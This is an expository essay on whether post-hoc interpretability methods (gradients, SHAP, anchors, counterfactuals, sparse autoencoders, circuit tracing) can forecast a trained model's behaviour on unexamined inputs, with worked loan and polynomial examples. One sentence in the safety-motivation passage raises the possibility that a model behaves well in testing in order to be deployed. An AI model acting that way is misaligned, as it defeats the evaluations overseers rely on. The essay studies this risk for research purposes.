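# Global versus local interpretability: can post-hoc explanations predict a trained model's behaviour?

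## The question, the terms and the argument

Interpretability is the study of what trained machine-learning models have learned and why they behave as they do. The field exists because engineers produce a model by designing a training procedure and running it on a large body of data. They specify how the model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. The survey uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it.

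Most interpretability work begins after training. Researchers explain single decisions, read properties off a network's internal state, or trace the internal steps behind one behaviour. They disagree about whether such findings add up to enough knowledge of the whole model to predict what it will do in situations nobody has examined. A bank might care because a regulator asks how its loan model treats people. The developer of a powerful language model has a more urgent reason, because it has to judge before release whether the model will do something dangerous afterwards.

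### Networks, data and rules

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers (pixel values, or codes standing for words) into output numbers (a probability for each label, or for each possible next word). It passes the input through many layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by learned numbers called weights and applies a simple non-linear step. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the intermediate results, called activations, change with every input. Christoph Molnar points out in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, that one prediction can take millions of multiplications, so nobody can follow the calculation by hand.

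Training starts from random weights. The usual procedure, gradient descent, repeatedly calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error on the training examples, then makes that change. Developers then check the model on test data, which they have held back from training. Test data normally comes from the same source as the training data, so its inputs are in-distribution, meaning that they are new to the model but similar in kind to the training inputs. Out-of-distribution inputs are of a different kind, and a good test score doesn't guarantee that the model will do well on them.

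In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on a toy task, classifying strings of parentheses as true or false. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones. Every training example either passed both rules, like (()()), or failed both, like (())))). The string ))(( passes the counting rule but fails the nesting rule. A network with a perfect score on training and test data might give either answer for this string, depending on its generalisation rule, meaning the rule it follows where the candidates disagree.

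### Local and global questions about a loan model

A post-hoc explanation is an account, produced after training, of how a model behaves. Some authors reserve the phrase for algorithms that score the inputs to a decision. In the broader sense, it also covers work on a network's internals, including mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the computations inside the network.

Lending is the standard example of the difference between local and global interpretability. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) treats "Why did the model reject this person's application?" as a local question and "How does the model work in general, for any applicant?" as a global one. In a loan example from *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026), income is a good local explanation for one applicant because the decision very probably stays the same when income is fixed and age varies.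 Income may still be a poor explanation across all applicants, because for others the outcome can depend on income and age together.

For example, suppose a model approves everyone who earns 40,000 or more, and below that line approves only people over 50. An applicant who earns 80,000 asks why she got her loan. "Because of your income" is a correct answer, since she would have been approved at any age. But she would get the same explanation from a second model that also approves everyone who earns 40,000 or more but rejects everyone below. The first model would approve a 55-year-old who earns 30,000 and the second would reject him, and nobody could tell from her explanation which model the bank uses. Ten thousand more explanations wouldn't help if they all came from people above the line.

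Molnar uses "global" for methods that describe a model's average behaviour over a dataset, but an average can hide how the model treats particular groups. If 95 in 100 applicants earn at least 40,000, changing everyone's age from 45 to 55 raises the first model's approval rate only from 95% to 100%. This makes age look like a minor factor, though it decides whether low earners are approved. Prediction requires global understanding in a stronger sense, meaning an account that holds across inputs and so determines what the model will do on ones not yet examined. The two-line rule is such an account for the loan model, but nobody has anything like it for a large language model.

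### Two meanings of implicit bias

The phrase "implicit bias" has two uses in this literature, and they are easy to confuse.

Modern networks have so many weights that many different settings fit the training data equally well, but gradient descent does not pick among them at random. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this effect implicit regularisation and defines it as a tendency towards some solutions over others that comes from the algorithm, the starting weights, the way the weights parameterise the function and the path of training, with no explicit penalty added. Researchers first studied the effect, also called implicit bias, in linear models, according to *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026). "Bias" is not a criticism here, and the effect is often why networks work well on new data at all.

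The other use comes from psychology and concerns a hidden tendency of one finished model, with social bias the best-known kind. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave language models a word-association test. In one version, the model gets a shuffled list of career and family words and must attach either "Ben" or "Julia" to each. A score of 1 means fully stereotyped pairing and 0 means none. Developers commonly train such models to avoid openly prejudiced statements, yet average scores across fifteen stereotypes were 0.41 for GPT-4.1, 0.59 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.52 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.46 for Llama 3.3.

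These models are older, and their scores are less useful than how those scores changed when the models reasoned before answering. Claude's score fell to 0.18, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used in place of GPT-4.1, scored 0.13. Gemini's and Llama's scores barely changed. Claude's score in one mode was therefore not a reliable estimate of its score in the other.

From here on, "implicit bias" without qualification means the preference of the training procedure, which can leave a tendency in the model. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) analyses gradient descent on data with a large majority group and a small minority. Training first approaches a "stereotypical predictor", which fits the majority and neglects whatever is specific to the minority, and it can stall there. In an image-classification experiment with a minority of about 3%, it took another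 469 passes through the training set, on average, to get from the stereotypical predictor to the corresponding one that reflects all the data, although the weights of the two differed by only about 0.6% in relative terms. A developer who stops training early therefore ends up with the stereotypical predictor and can't easily tell this from its weights.

Bell and Sagun (2022) describe a related effect in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*. If one group's examples follow a simple pattern and another's follow a complicated one, a model trained on both groups can show a wider accuracy gap between them than separate models trained on each group would.

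Hidden tendencies can also arise in other ways. Apsel and Jones discuss the view that implicit associations reflect how often words occur together. If so, much of a model's social bias may come directly from its training text. The text contains the patterns, and the implicit bias of training affects which ones the model learns, how early it learns them, and what it does when they conflict.

### The argument

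The following case against using post-hoc analysis to forecast a model's behaviour combines points from several authors who wrote for different purposes. None of them presents the argument in this form.

1. Post-hoc analyses describe what a model does on the inputs that someone has examined.
2. These descriptions fix the model's behaviour on other inputs only on the assumption that the model is regular in some way, for instance that its output changes slowly as the input changes.
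3. Which regularity the model has comes from the implicit bias of its training, and analysis of the finished model does not reveal that bias.
4. Dangerous behaviour tends to appear on inputs unlike those examined.

Therefore post-hoc analyses alone cannot forecast dangerous behaviour.

The opening premise seems almost trivial for explanations of single decisions. It matters more for work on a network's internals, where a finding can look general without being so. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that translates English into Spanish, with a neuron that makes it choose the masculine article *el*. In the toy training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could be responding to the profession, which would suggest a biased model, or to the person's sex, which would be ordinary grammar.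 Both readings fit the training data perfectly. A sentence about a female doctor would help to separate them, but the data contains none. The premise may not hold, however, for an analyst who could read a rule directly from the weights, since that analyst would not depend on a sample of inputs.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) proved, for several common explanation methods, a version of the claim that regularity must be assumed. The loan example already illustrates the main idea.

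The argument depends most on its premise about training, which is also the premise most open to challenge. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra gave an early statement of the idea behind it in her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient. She wrote that finding a feature in a fully trained model is, taken alone, "hardly informative about the inductive bias" behind it. (Inductive bias is the broader term for whatever inclines a learner towards some solutions over others.) In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she gave the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, even though these neurons seem essential. Saphra compares them to vestigial organs because they arose early and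 stayed, though the finished model does not need them.

In *Position* (2026), Biderman, Khan and colleagues, including Saphra, take this argument further. They write that interpretability researchers typically ask why a model did X on input Y, when the more scientific question is why the model developed the behaviour. An account of the training process would apply to any model the process produces, whereas a circuit found in one network may be missing from another trained from a different random start.

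However, there is a gap between these claims and the premise. A finished network's weights determine its output on every input, so whatever rule it follows is in the weights. Someone who could extract that rule would not need the training history to predict this particular model. Saphra's remark is about the bias of the process, and someone who does not know that bias can still know that a given network counts parentheses instead of checking how they nest. So the premise counts against forecasting only if extracting the rule is, in practice, too hard or too unreliable. Experiments have to settle that, and the answer may well differ between a toy classifier and a frontier language model.

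Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they expect analysis of internals to yield predictions about novel situations, and they doubt that accurate predictions are possible without it, because no finite set of behavioural tests can cover every situation a model might encounter. They concede that the strong versions of this hope require substantial progress in methods. The two sides overlap, since Biderman is an author of both papers and Saphra worked on the parentheses study, an attempt to do from internals exactly what is impossible according to the reconstructed argument.

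*Developmental Cognitive Interpretability*, a 2026 research agenda, gives the reason most specific to safety for expecting danger on untested inputs. Developers must gather their evidence on inputs that are safe to test, but deployment will eventually bring inputs on which misbehaviour could be catastrophic. Good behaviour in testing is also compatible with several underlying motives, including behaving well in order to be deployed. Some harms, however, occur on ordinary inputs. A loan model that treats older applicants unfairly does so on routine applications, and a local explanation may be well suited to catching it.

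The word "alone" also limits the conclusion. Saphra proposes studying training as a supplement to analysing finished models, and she accepts that this analysis can support simple claims, for example that certain neurons activate when a certain property is present.

### What would count as success

Researchers largely agree on the standard of success. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. Lee and colleagues want claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Biderman and colleagues cite Darwin, who in 1862 saw an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted that a moth with a tongue as long must exist, more than four decades before anyone found it.

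To meet this standard, an explanation of a network must correctly predict, in advance, how the network will behave on kinds of input that were not used to build the explanation. As Li and colleagues observe, this differs from the usual test in the field. Interpretability researchers mostly predict what will happen when they intervene on a network, say by disabling one part of it, and seldom predict what it will do with new inputs. An explanation that correctly predicts the effects of interventions may still fail to predict behaviour on new inputs.

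The prediction also has to be more accurate than a guess made without the explanation. The parentheses task is a useful test because nearly perfect scores on familiar strings are equally compatible with either answer to ))((. An analyst who consistently predicts the model's answer correctly must therefore be relying on something other than those scores.

Biderman and colleagues also want a more demanding forecast, one of a model's properties based on its training set-up, made before training has finished or even begun. Developers can already do this fairly well for a model's average error in predicting text. The narrower forecast would be enough for deciding whether to release an existing model, and it need not cover every input to be useful. Li and colleagues compare it to the tolerances of a well-understood instrument, which specify the conditions under which the instrument may fail.

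## What local explanations say about inputs they were not made for

The argument against forecasting from post-hoc analysis depends on the assumption that findings on examined inputs carry over to other inputs only if the model is regular in some way. For explanations of single predictions, this assumption is precise enough to prove or refute, and several theorems largely support it. However, some kinds of explanation are exceptions, and knowing that a model is regular does not always help predict its behaviour on other inputs.

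### Four kinds of explanation

The model is a function $f$ that turns an input into a score, and $x_0$ is the input whose prediction someone wants to understand. Each input has $d$ features, such as income and age.

A gradient explanation gives the rate at which the score changes as each feature changes slightly:

$$\nabla f(x_0)=\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x^{(1)}}(x_0),\ \dots,\ \frac{\partial f}{\partial x^{(d)}}(x_0)\right)$$

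A positive entry for income means that a slightly higher income would raise the score. LIME, a widely used tool, produces a similar explanation by running the model at random points around $x_0$ and fitting a linear model to the outputs.

SHAP, which comes from game theory, takes the gap between this applicant's score and the average score and divides it among the features. Let $v(J)$ be the average score when the features in the set $J$ keep the applicant's values and the other features take values from the data. The share of feature $j$ is

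$$\Phi_j=\sum_{J\not\ni j}\frac{|J|!\,(d-|J|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(J\cup\{j\})-v(J)\bigr)$$

Each bracket is the change in the average score from also fixing feature $j$. Weighting these changes by the fractions averages them over all orders of fixing the features.

The loan model approves everyone who earns 40,000 or more and, below that line, only people over 50. Approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0. If 95% of applicants earn at least 40,000 and half are over 50 at every income, the average score is 0.975. For a 45-year-old who earns 80,000, the average score is 1 with only her income fixed, 0.95 with only her age fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Income's share is the average of 1 − 0.975 and 1 − 0.95, which is 0.0375. Age's share is the average of 0.95 − 0.975 and 1 − 1, which is −0.0125. The two shares add up to 0.025, the gap between her score and the average for all applicants.

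For the rival model, which rejects everyone below 40,000, the same calculation gives 0.05 for income and 0 for age. SHAP therefore distinguishes two models that treat this applicant identically at every age. Gradients can't do this, because both models have a gradient of zero at her input. Because SHAP averages over other applicants, it draws on inputs far from hers and might reveal more about the model as a whole.

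An anchor consists of a rule that the input satisfies, such as "income of at least 40,000", and the rule's precision, which is the share of inputs satisfying it that get the same decision. A perfect anchor has a precision of 1. A counterfactual explanation is an input that gets a different decision, as in "with an income of 39,000, you would have been rejected". It is strong if it is guaranteed that no closer input gets a different decision, and weak otherwise. Practical tools search for counterfactuals using heuristics, so they produce weak ones.

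### When an explanation carries information

Günther and colleagues (current version November 2026) begin with the recipient's background knowledge. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of functions that she thinks the model could be. Learning the prediction at $x_0$ narrows this set to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, the functions that give the same prediction there. Learning the explanation narrows it further to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the functions that also have the same explanation.

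We draw $n$ new inputs at random and list every combination of outputs that the functions in each set can produce on them. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability, the list for $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ is shorter than the other list. If the two lists are always the same, the recipient can still believe anything about the new inputs that she could have believed before seeing the explanation.

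This is a weak requirement. An explanation meets it by restricting the model in a tiny neighbourhood of $x_0$, even if nobody can work out what the restriction is. But excluding a few functions is not enough. If the model is a shallow decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions about the features), its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is zero at $x_0$ excludes only trees with a cut exactly through $x_0$. Moving such a cut slightly produces a tree that fits the explanation and agrees with the old one on all the new inputs.

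Common explanations nevertheless fail the test when the recipient knows little about the model. Gradients are uninformative if she knows only that the model is differentiable, and remain so if she also knows a limit on its steepness. SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and even for models that add up a separate tree for each feature, although SHAP recovers every feature's contribution in those models exactly, apart from a constant. Anchors with a precision strictly between 0 and 1 are uninformative for deep trees, and weak counterfactuals are uninformative for deep trees, continuous functions and differentiable functions.

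Each proof builds a function that matches the model on the inputs that enter the explanation and differs from it on the new ones. This is easy for gradients, which depend only on the model's behaviour in a tiny ball around $x_0$. SHAP values depend on the model's overall average and its outputs on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with $x_0$. When features vary continuously, random new inputs almost never share one. A deep tree can therefore assign any output within a small box around each new input and correct the average elsewhere. SHAP values distinguished the two loan models only because there were no other candidates.

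The same methods become informative when the recipient knows that the model is simple enough. For gradients, this means that the gradient can change only at a limited rate, or that the model is a polynomial with limits on its degree and coefficients. For SHAP, anchors and weak counterfactuals, it means that the model is a tree of limited depth. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, so a tree that uses all of them to fit new inputs has none left to match the explanation as well.

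Perfect anchors and strong counterfactuals are exceptions. Günther and colleagues proved that they are informative even for arbitrarily deep trees, because a perfect anchor guarantees the same decision for every input in its box, and a strong counterfactual guarantees it for every input closer than the counterfactual. The premise about regularity is therefore slightly too strong. But these guarantees are hard to obtain. If one input in 10,000 inside a box gets a different decision, a test of 10,000 random inputs from the box will find none of these about 37% of the time. Certainty requires either an assumption about the model or a proof that covers the whole region, and even then nothing follows about inputs outside that region.

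Collecting more explanations doesn't remove the problem. Günther and colleagues extended their negative results to any finite number of explanations, provided that imperfect anchors do not overlap. Overlapping anchors can together determine decisions that neither determines alone. Suppose 10% of the inputs in a box are exceptions that get a different decision from the rest, and a smaller box inside it holds a fifth of the inputs, half of them exceptions. The smaller box then contains all the exceptions, so the decision is known everywhere else in the larger box.

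These theorems concern what a recipient can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make some models merely improbable, which would often be enough in practice. Their framework also covers only tabular data, so it does not directly apply to language models.

### A worked example with polynomials

A model with one input is enough to see why extra explanations don't help. Suppose an analyst knows the value and the gradient of $f$ at the points $x_1,\dots,x_m$. Define a second function:

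$$g(x)=f(x)+c\,(x-x_1)^2(x-x_2)^2\cdots(x-x_m)^2$$

At each explained point, one of the factors is zero, so $g$ and $f$ have the same value there. Because that factor is squared, the gradient of the added term is zero there too, so the gradients of $g$ and $f$ also agree. Everywhere else, the difference between them depends on $c$, which can be any number.

Suppose $f(x)=x$ is explained at 1, 2 and 3, where each explanation gives a slope of 1. The function $g(x)=f(x)+c(x-1)^2(x-2)^2(x-3)^2$ has the same values and slopes at those points for any constant $c$. At $x=4$ the product of the squares is 9 × 4 × 1 = 36, so $f(4)=4$, but $g(4)$ is 13 when $c=0.25$ and −5 when $c=-0.25$. Each further explanation only adds another squared factor to the product. Replacing $c$ with a suitable polynomial can give $g$ any chosen values at any finite number of new points.

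Now suppose the analyst also knows that the second derivative of $f$, the rate at which its slope changes, never exceeds $M$ in size. At a distance $t$ from $x_0$, the slope can then differ from the slope at $x_0$ by at most $Mt$. Adding up these differences over a distance $d$ gives a limit on the error of a straight-line forecast:

$$\bigl|f(x_0+d)-f(x_0)-f'(x_0)\,d\bigr|\ \le\ \int_0^d Mt\,dt=\frac{Md^2}{2}$$

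With $M=0.1$ and $d=2$, the error is at most 0.2. If the forecast score is 0.8, the true score is at least 0.6, so a bank that approves everyone above 0.5 is certain to approve the applicant. At twice the distance, the error could reach 0.8, which is too large to predict the bank's decision from the forecast.

The limit also rules out the trick with the added term. The second derivative of that term reaches $386c$ between 1 and 4, so setting $M=0.1$ keeps $c$ below about 0.00026 and the change at $x=4$ below 0.01. Günther and colleagues use the same inequality for models with many features, where $M$ limits how fast the gradient can change.

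None of the explanations contains $M$, however, so the analyst has to get it from somewhere else. Günther and colleagues suggest publishing each gradient with a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius, and they prove that this augmented explanation is informative for all functions of limited steepness. But whoever publishes it must first establish that the limit holds for every input within the radius, which is a small global problem.

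### Explanations can mislead close to home

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (published in PNAS in 2024) that explanations from SHAP and similar methods can be unreliable even very near the input they were made for. Their results cover every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A complete method produces scores that add up to the difference between the model's output at $x_0$ and its average output on some baseline data. A linear method, applied to a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, scores each feature by its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a line from a baseline input to $x_0$.

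Suppose a user wants to know whether the score rises or falls as income increases near an applicant's present income. Any decision rule that relies only on the attributions has a worst-case success rate on models where the score rises and another on models where it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that these two rates add up to at most 1, which is the total a coin toss achieves, with a half for each. The proof requires baseline data that extends beyond that neighbourhood and a class of models rich enough to include certain piecewise linear functions, which neural networks of reasonable size can represent.

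With a single feature, completeness makes the attribution equal to the applicant's score minus the average score. If her score is 0.7 and the average is 0.5, income gets +0.2. That number is the same whether the score rises or falls around her income, as long as the average stays at 0.5. A positive attribution therefore does not show that earning more would help her. Similarly, an attribution of zero does not mean that the feature is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival.

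A worst-case theorem might apply only to highly unusual models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often attributions have the wrong sign, on average, for some very simple ones. They used functions of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, and compared the sign of the attribution with the function's true direction of change at $x=1$. Under a mild condition on the baseline, the sign is wrong between a quarter and half of the time.

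The test for informativeness sets a minimum, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues consider decisions that people make with explanations. They proved that, for small enough changes, the plain gradient shows perfectly whether a feature matters, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing. Their impossibility result still holds if every candidate model has limited steepness, so regularity alone does not make the more elaborate methods reliable. A forecast therefore needs both a regular model and an explanation that can use the regularity.

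They advise querying the model directly. For example, if an X-ray classifier has a known limit on its steepness, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to test whether a watermark covering ten pixels affects its output. The test detects over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. In the worst case, though, the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features. The method again depends on knowing the model's regularity, since without a limit on steepness the output could spike between any two of the inputs tested.

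### Putting all the local explanations together

If finitely many explanations are too few, we can consider having all of them. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) analysed this case in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* for classifiers with $n$ binary features and a binary output, which have $2^n$ possible inputs.

A sufficient reason for one decision is a set of features that, if their values stay fixed, guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take. A contrastive reason is a set of features whose change can flip the decision. A global sufficient reason is a set of features that is sufficient for every input, so the model's decision never depends on any other feature.

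Bassan and colleagues proved that local and global explanations are dual. Any global sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every contrastive reason of every input. If it missed one, changing that reason's features could flip a decision while all the supposedly sufficient features stayed the same. A hitting set is a set that overlaps with every set on a list, and the smallest hitting set for all the local contrastive reasons is the smallest global sufficient reason.

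Their illustration uses the list {1,2}, {2,3,4}, {4,5,6} and gives the hitting set {2,4}, since feature 2 is in the first two sets and feature 4 is in the last. The sets {1,4}, {2,5} and {2,6} are equally small hitting sets. The example shows what a hitting set is, but its list could not be complete for any real classifier. If changing features 1 and 2 together flips a decision, then changing them one at a time must flip it at one of the two steps. Some input therefore has a contrastive reason with only one feature, and the complete list must include that reason.

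Suppose the loan model's features are "high income", "over 50" and "owns a phone", and it approves anyone who has a high income or is over 50. Changing income flips the decision for a younger high earner, and changing age flips it for an older low earner. Either change flips it for a younger low earner, while an older high earner is rejected only if both change. The minimal contrastive reasons are therefore {income}, {age} and {income, age}, and their smallest hitting set (the smallest set that shares a feature with each reason) is {income, age}. If all the explanations come from high earners, however, the only reasons listed are {income} and {income, age}. The smallest hitting set is then {income}, and the analyst wrongly concludes that age never matters.

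Local explanations therefore add up to a global one, but the theorem requires an explanation for every input, and 30 yes-or-no features give more than a billion inputs. The global explanation also identifies only the features that matter, and that is not enough to predict the model's decisions. For example, a model that approves people who have a high income or are over 50 has the global sufficient reason {income, age}, and so does a model that requires both. Only the first would approve an applicant over 50 with a low income.

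It may be better to look for the global explanation directly. Bassan and colleagues compared how hard it is to decide whether a sufficient reason of a given size exists, for one input and for all inputs:

| Model | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | coNP-complete |

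A polynomial-time algorithm is one whose work grows manageably with the size of the problem. No such algorithm exists for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problems would probably stay hard even for someone who could solve NP-complete problems instantly.

For linear models, the local task is easier than the global one. The score is a sum of weights times feature values, so each feature's contribution is known for a given applicant, and an algorithm can pick the largest. The global task requires checking that the remaining features cannot change the decision for any applicant. This is as hard as the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a given list add up to a target.

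The order reverses for networks and trees, because a single decision can have an enormous number of minimal sufficient reasons. Suppose a model outputs yes if at least 10 of 20 features are present. For an input with all 20 present, any 10 of them suffice, so there are 184,756 minimal reasons. Bassan and colleagues proved that there is always exactly one global minimal sufficient reason. An algorithm can find it by starting with all the features and trying to drop each in turn, in any order. For a network, this takes one check per feature.

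Each of those checks is coNP-complete for a network, so even the easier task is computationally hard. The comparison also depends on the question, since deciding whether a feature is necessary for a network's decision takes polynomial time for one input but is coNP-complete for all inputs. Even so, the results count against treating global understanding as a collection of local explanations, because for some questions about networks, producing that collection is harder than answering the global question directly.

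### Real networks are not arbitrary functions

The negative theorems concern arbitrary functions, but the networks people deploy have been trained. A network that has learned to assess loans is unlikely to have a spike in its output at exactly the next applicant's income. Nagarajan and Li (2021), in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, start from the idea that the networks gradient descent finds may belong to a much simpler subset of all the functions a network could represent. One way to measure their simplicity is to see how far from its original input a local explanation remains accurate.

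"A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability" fits a linear explanation at one data point and measures how well it matches the model's output at neighbouring points. Explanations of a simple model stay accurate over wide neighbourhoods that overlap heavily, while explanations of a complicated model are accurate only over small, separate ones. The paper's measure of separateness runs from 1, when all the neighbourhoods coincide, to $\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ training examples, when none overlap and the paper's mathematical guarantee becomes empty.

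On networks trained for several standard regression tasks, Nagarajan and Li found neighbourhoods wide enough that the measure grew only as about $m^{0.2}$, and the explanations still fitted reasonably well. For 10,000 examples, $m^{0.2}$ is about 6, while $\sqrt{m}$ is 100. They also found that as neighbourhoods widened, the explanations' error on new data came closer to their error on the data used to fit them. For these networks, local explanations did carry over to inputs that nobody had explained, but those inputs came from the same distribution as the old ones. Nagarajan and Li acknowledge that their guarantees become far too loose for data with many features, such as images.

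Bilodeau and colleagues tested the reply more directly. They trained ten small networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They then shifted one feature of a test input by up to 10% of its range and recorded the network's output. They used the explanations to predict whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, smoothed gradients and LIME did much better than chance on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images.

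The image result may look worse than it is, because these tests treated each pixel as a feature and people rarely ask about single pixels. The results on tabular data are more instructive. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that gradients did well there because the networks had learned fairly simple functions, as the reply would lead one to expect, but SHAP still failed on the same networks. Without considerable extra knowledge about the data and the model, a user cannot tell in advance whether a given method will work.

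The reply is correct that training produces regularities in networks and that some explanations can exploit them. But this supports the premise more than it refutes it, because the regularity is information that the explanation does not supply. Developers can also impose regularity. Günther and colleagues mention image classifiers that other researchers trained under a strict limit on steepness. In that case the assurance comes from how the developers built the model, not from a post-hoc explanation.

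### The defence from medicine

A different defence considers whether explanations help the people who use them, rather than what they guarantee. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, respond to critics who regard post-hoc explanations as rationalisations because they only approximate what a model does. They point out that human experts also give explanations that do not match the process behind their judgements, and other people rely on them anyway. Scientific models and idealisations are literally false but aid understanding.

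Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists used an AI system to look for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Adding heatmaps of the regions that influenced the system made the radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate. They became more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Wang and Yin, in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed.

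That second finding is evidence of the ability at issue, and it is compatible with the theorems. People who extrapolate from an explanation of a fairly smooth model will often be right. The theorems show only that the explanation is not enough to justify the extrapolation. A doctor who sees many patients can benefit from advice that is right more often than not, especially if she can check it against her own reading of the image.

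The evidence from users is mixed, however. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge studies in which explanations made people more likely to defer to the machine, or made human–AI teams perform worse. People who find explanations useful may also be unable to check them. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and about three-quarters reported that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Yet 44% named not knowing how to check an explanation's quality as a difficulty, and nearly a quarter either had not tested whether their explanations matched the model or had assumed they did. The paper also used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from 2023 and 2024, and found a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve in only 11% of them.

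Hatherley and colleagues concede that post-hoc explanations cannot reliably detect when a model relies on a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but has no real connection with the answer. This matters for forecasting because a classifier that has learned to associate one hospital's watermark with disease may do very well on that hospital's X-rays and fail on those from other hospitals. They also deny that explanations could be a "silver bullet", because they see the opacity of medical AI as a collection of separate technical challenges and ethical risks. They want explanations to be used alongside other measures, including training for clinicians and close monitoring of a system's performance after deployment.

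## Describing a whole network: features, circuits and weights

An analyst who could work out a network's rule from its weights alone would avoid the limits of explaining single predictions. Researchers have learned to interpret parts of networks, but mostly by using data, so their explanations still depend partly on the inputs they examined.

### Features

The simplest parts to study are single neurons, each of which contributes one number to a layer's activations. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. A concept then corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular pattern of values across the neurons.

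A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover these directions. Let $a$ be the list of activations at one layer for one word of text. An encoder turns $a$ into a much longer list $f$, and a decoder uses $f$ to rebuild the original:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $f$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise the following sum over a large number of activations:

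$$\underbrace{\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2}_{\text{reconstruction loss}}+\ \lambda\underbrace{\sum_i f_i}_{\text{sparsity penalty}}$$

The reconstruction loss pushes the features to reproduce the activations closely, and the penalty keeps most features at zero for any given word. Developers often fix the length of every direction at 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

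Suppose two neurons represent three features, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activation (2, 0) is twice the first direction. It is also three times the first plus one each of the other two, because the three directions sum to zero. Both versions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the penalty is 2λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the version with a single active feature.

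That preference is an assumption about how networks represent things, and it can't settle every case. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if two features always occur together in the data, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. An autoencoder trained on the strings from the parentheses task, where the counting and nesting rules always agree, could find a feature for "true" strings without showing whether that feature tracks counting or nesting.

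### Circuits on one prompt

A circuit is a set of parts and connections that together produce some behaviour. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed a way to find circuits made of features in language models. They applied it to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku and to a smaller model with 18 layers.

Both models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Attention layers copy information from one position to another, and layers called MLPs process each position separately. Every layer reads the residual stream and adds its result to it.

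The method first trains a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to imitate the MLPs' outputs instead of rebuilding its own input. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the small model's MLPs with their largest transcoder, the most likely next word matched the original model's on half of their test prompts.

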